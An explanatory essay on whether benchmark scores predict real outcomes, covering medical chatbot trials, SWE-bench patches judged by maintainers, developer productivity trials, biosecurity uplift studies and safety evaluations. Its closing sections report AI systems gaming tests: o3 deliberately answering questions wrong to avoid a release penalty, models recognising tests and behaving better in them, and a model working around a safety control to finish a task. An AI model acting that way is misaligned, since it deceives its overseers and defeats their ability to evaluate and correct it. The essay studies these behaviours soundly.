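Language models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

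In the trial, 1,298 participants in the UK each considered one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly internet search and their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

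Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 47%.

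The drop from 95% to 34% is about 61 percentage points. Some of it occurred during the conversation and some afterwards.

| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions per user response (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
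| Control | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Users often left out information the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, it usually mentioned wrong ones too. About 34% of the models' suggestions were correct, as were 39% of the conditions users finally listed, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Part of the 61 points may reflect the length of the lists, since users named only 1.33 conditions on average and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one.

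Bean and colleagues tested whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with their users' accuracy. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%.

That looks like a failed surrogate, but the comparison's 30 data points come from pairing ten scenarios with three models, so it mainly shows that a model's knowledge of a topic doesn't predict how well people handle that topic with its help. A developer choosing between models needs to know whether people succeed more often with the higher-scoring model, and three models are too few to tell.

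Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing a course of action, and did not predict which ones they would find hard when naming conditions.

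The participants in the medical trial were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on benchmarks, but they think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, by Naveen Raman and colleagues, describes a 2026 study by Jason Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. A language model led the workers to reconsider their diagnoses, and they preferred the notes they wrote with its help. But they did not get better at giving tests to the patients who needed them, so their favourable opinion was a poor surrogate for better care. The paper also cites an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues (2026) of the accuracy, references and readability of chatbots' answers,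 but the audit does not measure what people do with those answers.

### Which part of the gap a better benchmark could close

Raman and colleagues divide the assumptions behind a medical benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that patients describe their symptoms as completely as a doctor would. Researchers can test them with transcripts alone. Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the conversation, for example that patients follow the advice. Researchers need data on people's decisions or health to test these.

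They applied this division to Bean and colleagues' trial by relaxing one assumption at a time. When patients' own messages replaced the doctors' descriptions, the models' accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. When the models had to hold a conversation instead of answering a single message, it fell to 64%. The rest of the drop occurred because people, not models, gave the final answer:

95 − 12 (patients' wording) − 19 (conversation) − 30 (people's decisions) = 34

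A better benchmark could account for the 31 points due to task assumptions by using real patients' messages and longer conversations. Paul Hager and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a 2024 study in which no patients took part. Models that did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on real hospital cases. But no benchmark can account for the other 30 points unless it includes people. The quality of a model's advice would be a reasonable substitute for the quality of patients' decisions if a behavioural study showed that patients nearly always followed the advice, but it was not a reasonable substitute in this trial.

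The split is approximate, since relaxing the two task assumptions in the opposite order would change the 12 and the 19, though not their sum. Raman and colleagues do not expect the same numbers elsewhere. Evidence from software maintainers contradicts their suggestion that benchmarks represent real use well in fields such as programming, where a computer can run and check the model's work.

### Code that passes its tests

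SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source software projects. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and succeeds if the patched program passes the project's tests. A human contributor's patch must also satisfy a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the project.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reported a small comparison of these two standards. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model's patches passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff examined 15 patches and found none ready to merge. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. The four that had passed the tests would have needed about 26 more minutes of work each, so an unacceptable patch might still save a developer time.

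In March 2026 METR published a larger review, in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects judged 296 patches by five models without being told who or what had written them. They also judged 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which gave a model with 34% of its patches accepted an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were unacceptable.

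METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model would complete with a 50% success rate. The estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
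| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The differences between models are more informative about surrogacy than the overall gap. Claude 4 Opus passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches because many of the additional passing patches were badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed only slightly more tests than Claude 4 Opus, and its main improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude 4 Opus but wrote noticeably worse code. Code quality does not affect the test score, so the score can miss a real improvement or fail to distinguish two models that maintainers would rate differently.

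Across the five models, the two estimates of task length have a rank correlation of 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with anything from a useless surrogate to a very good one. Some correlation is automatic, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that contributors write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other solutions that work. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, which suggests that lenient tests were the larger problem in its sample.

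*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) applied a check close to Prentice's fourth condition to another programming task, in which AI agents wrote tests to detect a known bug. Before the bug is fixed, a developer can see only whether the new test fails on the faulty code, as it should. A useful test must also pass once the bug is fixed and keep failing after changes that don't fix it. Of 722 tests that failed on the faulty code, only 28.8% met both of these further requirements.

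Yan and colleagues then checked whether adding an LLM judge that read the agent's steps improved predictions of which tests were useful, compared with using only the visible result and the cost of the attempt. Four smaller judges made no detectable improvement. The largest raised the chance of ranking a useful test above a useless one by five percentage points, but simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, gave most of the same gain. This evidence is about individual outputs, so it doesn't show whether a model with a higher score writes more useful tests.

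### Experiments with software developers

Most developers want to get more done, and a mergeable patch is still only a step towards that. In a randomised trial from February to June 2025, METR directly tested whether AI helps them do so. The abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 16 developers who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

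In its February 2026 update, METR gives the result as a 19% increase in task time when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This was surprising, since METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of all tasks that take people an hour. The developers themselves thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

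METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR believes the true benefit was larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have affected who took part. For these reasons, the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up doesn't measure how much the newer models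 helped.

Surveys and transcript analysis, which cost less than a trial, have given higher estimates of the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI and working three times as fast. Speed can overstate value because AI may lead people to do quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that their project hardly needs. METR also had an LLM judge read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings were 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher regards as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. Both measures are surrogates, and the 2025 trial is a reason to distrust self-reports in particular.

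Faster coding may also not increase a company's output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. This evidence is observational, but it fits the maintainers' complaints about badly written patches that pass tests.

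METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A test of trial-level surrogacy requires this kind of comparison between models, but the pilot supplies only one data point because it compared one pair of models on one task.

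The most recent models still fall short of some practical standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### Why a gap in levels does not refute surrogacy

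Such gaps are good evidence that a score of 70% does not mean the model will do 70% of someone's work. Researchers often present them as evidence against benchmarks themselves, but a surrogate does not have to equal the true outcome. Blood pressure can be a surrogate for stroke even though one is measured in millimetres of mercury and the other as a percentage of patients. Trial-level surrogacy depends on whether differences in S predict differences in T.

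The following invented example compares two benchmarks for the same four models.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Tasks that users complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 26% | 20% |
| 2 | 70% | 38% | 26% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 4 | 90% | 32% | 38% |

Benchmark A overstates users' success by 46 points on average, and the gap grows as the models improve. Benchmark A is still a perfect surrogate for choosing among these models, because a 10-point difference in score always corresponds to a 6-point difference in users' success. Benchmark B has the same average as users' success but is uncorrelated with it. Someone who compared only the average gaps would therefore wrongly choose Benchmark B.

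The medical trial could fit either pattern. In Raman and colleagues' breakdown, users gave a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one in conversation (34% against 64%). If that proportion stayed the same and a model mentioned a relevant condition 84% of the time, users would give one about 45% of the time. A benchmark that measured performance in conversation would then be a useful surrogate, even though users would still do worse than the model. But if the better model also suggested more wrong conditions, users might do no better than before.

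Slower progress on T than on S isn't enough to reject a surrogate either. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference was smaller when METR included only the best models of their time, and it was reversed in one of the three projects. Even if the difference is real, it might only mean that a given gain in score corresponds to a smaller gain in acceptance. Pairs such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, which have similar scores but different acceptance rates, are stronger evidence against the surrogate because no conversion from S to T can account for them.

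Outcome levels matter when a health service or a software company is deciding whether to use AI at all. In the medical trial, people with chatbots did worse than the control group at naming conditions, and in METR's 2025 trial, developers worked faster without AI. These results cannot show whether a benchmark is a good way to choose between models, because the people working without AI have no benchmark score.

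### Data that could answer the question

None of the datasets above can show whether gains in benchmark scores predict gains in what people achieve. METR's fixed-task pilot compared only two models, the medical trial compared three, and the maintainers' review compared five. Epoch's test covered six, but if the only outcome is whether a model meets the employee standard, all six have the same T, so nothing can correlate with it. Chatbot Arena has votes on many more models, but the votes record which answers people prefer, not what people accomplish with them.

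A suitable study would randomly assign each person to one of many models and measure their success at the same tasks. Like a validation of reward models, it would need about 27 models to estimate the correlation with reasonable precision. Such a study would not be very expensive in medicine. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each and had about 330 people per model, so payments for 27 models would total roughly £20,000, before staff and computing costs.

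Precision is the harder problem. With 600 responses per model, a success rate of about one third has a standard error of at least 1.9 percentage points. If users' results differ as little between models as they did in the medical trial, much of the measured variation between models will be noise that researchers have to correct for.

Adding much older models would increase the variation but could create a misleading correlation, just as pooling prompt edits with model replacements can. The researchers would therefore need enough models of similar age to check the relation within each generation.

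### Construct validity

Many critics of benchmarks apply a different standard, construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. To judge whether a test measures a construct, psychologists check, for example, that the questions cover all of it, that scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct, and that the scores do not merely reflect something else, such as reading speed. In 2025 papers, Ahmed Alaa and colleagues proposed this standard for medical AI benchmarks, and Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues proposed it for AI evaluation in general.

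The best argument for construct validity is that a general-purpose model has no single T. People use the same model to write code, plan holidays and interpret symptoms, and nobody could run a trial for every use. A sound measure of a broad ability such as medical reasoning would be informative about many uses, including new ones that have no outcome data. Construct validity also helps explain why a score is misleading. In METR's 2025 comparison, for instance, the agent sometimes found the original human solution online. METR excluded those attempts because a model that copies an answer has not demonstrated programming ability, even if its code passes every test.

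Construct validity is also the natural standard for the part of the medical gap that a benchmark can close. Raman and colleagues link construct validity to their task assumptions. A test of medical advice that uses only doctors' tidy descriptions leaves out part of the skill of advising patients.

But a test can measure its construct well and still be a poor surrogate. HbA1c is a good measure of average blood glucose, but it was not a reliable guide to survival in ACCORD. Similarly, a flawless test of medical reasoning would not show whether patients recognise the correct suggestion among several wrong ones. Psychologists can assess a test's criterion validity by checking it against a later outcome, as when a university compares applicants' test scores with their later grades. Applying this check across many models, with T measured in their users, would be almost the same as testing trial-level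 surrogacy, and it would need the same missing data.

A benchmark can also have poor construct validity and still predict which model helps people more. Suppose a programming benchmark partly measures how well a model remembers public code, and newer models happen to be better at both remembering code and programming. The benchmark's scores would predict which model helps programmers more, but only until a model's developer improved its memory of public code without improving its programming.

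## Safety evaluations whose true outcome is not observed

With enough money and participants, researchers could measure what people achieve with each of many models, but no budget would let them observe the true outcome of some safety evaluations. For example, when developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the true outcome (T) is the harm from an attack that they intend to prevent. The intervention (Z) is releasing a new model or removing a safeguard from an old one, and the surrogate (S) is a test score.

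As long as no model has contributed to such an attack, T is zero for all of them and can't correlate with any score. Waiting hardly helps, because ten years would pass without a disaster 90% of the time if the annual risk were 1%, and 99% of the time if it were 0.1%. A decade without one would therefore do little to distinguish the two risks.

### From question sets to real harm

Developers rely on a series of surrogates instead. The cheapest are sets of questions for a model, such as why a laboratory procedure went wrong. In a second kind of study, novices answer such questions with or without a model's help. Supervised laboratory trials come closer to T, because novices have to carry out harmless procedures that need similar skills to harmful ones. Real harm also depends on whether someone wants to cause it, can obtain the materials and escapes detection, none of which laboratory trials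 measure.

Each step from question scores to laboratory success to harm weakens the evidence. Suppose that, across models, laboratory success has a correlation of 0.7 with both question scores and harm, and that scores are related to harm only through laboratory success. The correlation between scores and harm is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so scores account for only 24% of the variation in harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how one developer uses these scores. The company's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type.

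Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions, where Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks, where the notable level is 0.80. Anthropic plans to drop another automated test because it doubts that a high score means the model's designs would work. Expert biologists who worked with the model gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means that it matches a world-leading expert.

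There is no formula for turning these results into a decision. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident about the CB-1 threshold, but treated the model as having crossed it. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had made the same judgement about CB-2 for the earlier Mythos 5 in June 2026, calling it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The question sets were more useful when models did badly on them. As METR (2026) points out, a company could once help rule out a risk by showing that its model knew less than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score does not show whether a novice could use the knowledge.

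### A randomised trial in the laboratory

The best evidence on that question comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

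Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without. The table lists this result alongside tests of models from the same period. The figure for novices answering questions comes from a separate study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on solving laboratory problems | OpenAI's o3 alone, against virologists in their own specialties | o3 did better than 94% of them |
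| Eight sets of computer-based tasks | Novices with models, against novices with the internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Three core laboratory tasks | The same | 5.2% against 6.6% completed them |
| A typical laboratory task, estimated from all five | The same | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The result surprised forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Hong and colleagues put the predicted completion rates at 27% with models and 12% without. According to METR, several people somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk after learning the result.

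So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result doesn't show that the models gave no help. For the main outcome, the ratio of the two success rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of people without them. The pooled estimate of 1.42 seems the fairest summary, although the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

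This trial, like METR's 2025 trial with software developers, compared people with and without access to models, so it can't show whether models with higher question scores help novices more.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, gives a reason to think that they might. Many people had blamed the poor results on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience. The analysis looked at one task that begins with choices a computer can make. Of the 60 people with models who got as far as requesting materials, 31 used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt, often after bad advice. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded. This estimate is probably too high, since the people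 who chose correctly may have been more capable in other ways. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

The trial does not cover Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 or the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), because no participant used them. GPT-5 was available to participants for about the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. The trial also does not cover experts, who can recognise bad advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against treating inexperience as protection, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

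### Accelerated approval and aducanumab

Medicine has a procedure for acting before the true outcome is known. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. This standard is much weaker than any of the three families of criteria. In exchange, the company must usually run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

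The best-known case is aducanumab, an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials with about 3,300 patients, then stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. In the complete data, plaques had shrunk in both trials, but the high dose had slowed mental decline by 22% in one and had not helped in the other.

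In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against accepting the favourable trial as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, using plaque reduction as the surrogate. About a third of patients on the high dose developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Biogen had until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial, but in January 2024 it gave up the drug and ended the trial, citing its business priorities, so nobody will learn whether aducanumab worked. The surrogate may still have some value, since a similar antibody, lecanemab, removed plaques and slowed decline by 27% in a large trial.

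Confirmatory trials are often late. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished trials, and that 35 of those 104 had passed a planned completion date. Many trials also fail to find a benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years. In 20 cases a confirmatory trial showed longer survival or better quality of life, in 19 it did not, and seven were unresolved. The FDA converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine became permanent without evidence of either benefit. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approving a drug.

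### What could confirm a safety evaluation

A confirmatory trial for a drug measures the true outcome, T, but no ethical study could measure it for biological weapons. The nearest equivalent is to release a model based on its question scores and then run a laboratory trial. This would test whether question scores predict practical skill, but not whether practical skill predicts harm. METR proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check the question sets that developers use between trials.

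Timing is one obstacle. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and developers launched four leading models while it was under way. A company would fall far behind its competitors if it waited for such a trial before each release, but otherwise the results would be about an old model. METR's proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result. A developer can do this when users reach the model through its servers, but if it has published the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies the way a drugmaker can withdraw a drug.

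Sample size is a harder problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. Estimating trial-level surrogacy across 27 models, the number suggested earlier for reward models, would take about 9,000 people. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. METR notes that most of this was fixed, so adding a few models would be relatively cheap, but testing 27 seems infeasible.

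Studies outside the laboratory can recruit more people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that compared an unreleased model against internet access, using 527 teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Researchers could also use outcomes that more people reach, such as progress through the steps of a procedure. But progress would be another surrogate, and it may not predict whether people finish the task. In Active Site's trial, people with models got further at nearly every step but did not finish the core tasks more often.

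### Incidents and near misses

Developers can also look for events that are less serious but more frequent than a disaster. For biological misuse, these might include blocked attempts to get help with a weapon, or safeguard bypasses that outside testers discovered. Unlike test scores, these events involve real users or real weaknesses.

The number of recorded events is a poor measure of risk because it depends on how thoroughly people monitor for them. Suppose users make 500 dangerous attempts in one year and the developer detects 20% of them, or 100. The next year, users make 300 attempts and the developer, with better monitoring, detects 60% of them, or 180. The recorded number rises by 80% although attempts fell by 40%. A developer could estimate its detection rate by having testers make simulated attempts, but the testers may not behave like real attackers.

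Minor events can also have different causes from major ones. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* distinguishes laboratory accidents, which are frequent but usually limited, from deliberate misuse, which is rarer and often more severe. A fall in accidents could reflect better training, which would do little to stop someone who intends harm. Baker's criterion about similar mechanisms addresses this problem in medicine.

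Incidents are more useful for contradicting a claim of safety than for supporting one. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions as "very low". In 2026 it raised that estimate to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it also found that the model had worked around a safety control to finish a task in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. Nobody was harmed, but even one such case shows that a control can fail.

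### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, because test prompts tend to be artificial, and it may then behave differently. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during simulated conversations that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests. The same year, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research gave o3 documents indicating that a high score on a chemistry test would count against its release. In at least one run, o3 deliberately answered some questions wrong.

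The concern remains with newer models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports no deliberate underperformance in monitored use. However, it also says the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so a lack of suspicious remarks there is less reassuring.

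Test recognition undermines Prentice's fourth condition. Suppose an old model never recognises tests and gives harmful answers 2% of the time, both in tests and after release. A new model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but gives harmful answers 20% of the time otherwise. Its harmful answer rate is also 2% in tests (10% × 20%), but 20% after release. The two models therefore have the same S but very different T. Past data would not help much, because a relation between scores and behaviour among models that could not recognise tests may not hold for models that can.

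A model that recognises a test can hide an ability, but it can't answer hard virology questions without the knowledge, so high scores on tests of dangerous abilities remain informative. Low scores on those tests, and good behaviour in tests of conduct, are less informative. Low scores can be misleading even when the model doesn't recognise the test, because refusals lower them. Anthropic therefore runs many of its biology tests on a version of the model trained without the usual refusals, though even this version occasionally refuses.

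### Acting on unvalidated scores

Prentice wanted a strict standard because a bad surrogate can lead doctors to give patients a harmful drug. In biological safety, wrongly treating a model as safe could contribute to many deaths, which is much worse than inconveniencing researchers by wrongly treating it as dangerous. It can therefore be reasonable to act on an unvalidated surrogate.

Suppose leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be 100 times as bad as putting safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. Before testing, the developer puts that chance at 5%. The test wrongly flags 30% of harmless models, but nobody knows whether it catches 95% of dangerous ones or only half.

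| Dangerous models that the test flags | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 8% | 3.6% |

If the test flags a model, the developer should add safeguards whichever row is right. If the test doesn't flag it, the developer can omit safeguards only if the test is very good. An unvalidated surrogate can therefore justify caution, but using it to declare a model safe requires much stronger evidence. Anthropic's handling of CB-1 follows this logic, since the company applied safeguards without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

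The argument depends on caution continuing to do little harm. Filters that block dangerous biology also block students and vaccine researchers, and this harm grows as models become more useful to science. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for both medicine and weapons (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). METR recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, partly because developers need time and user feedback to reduce false alarms.
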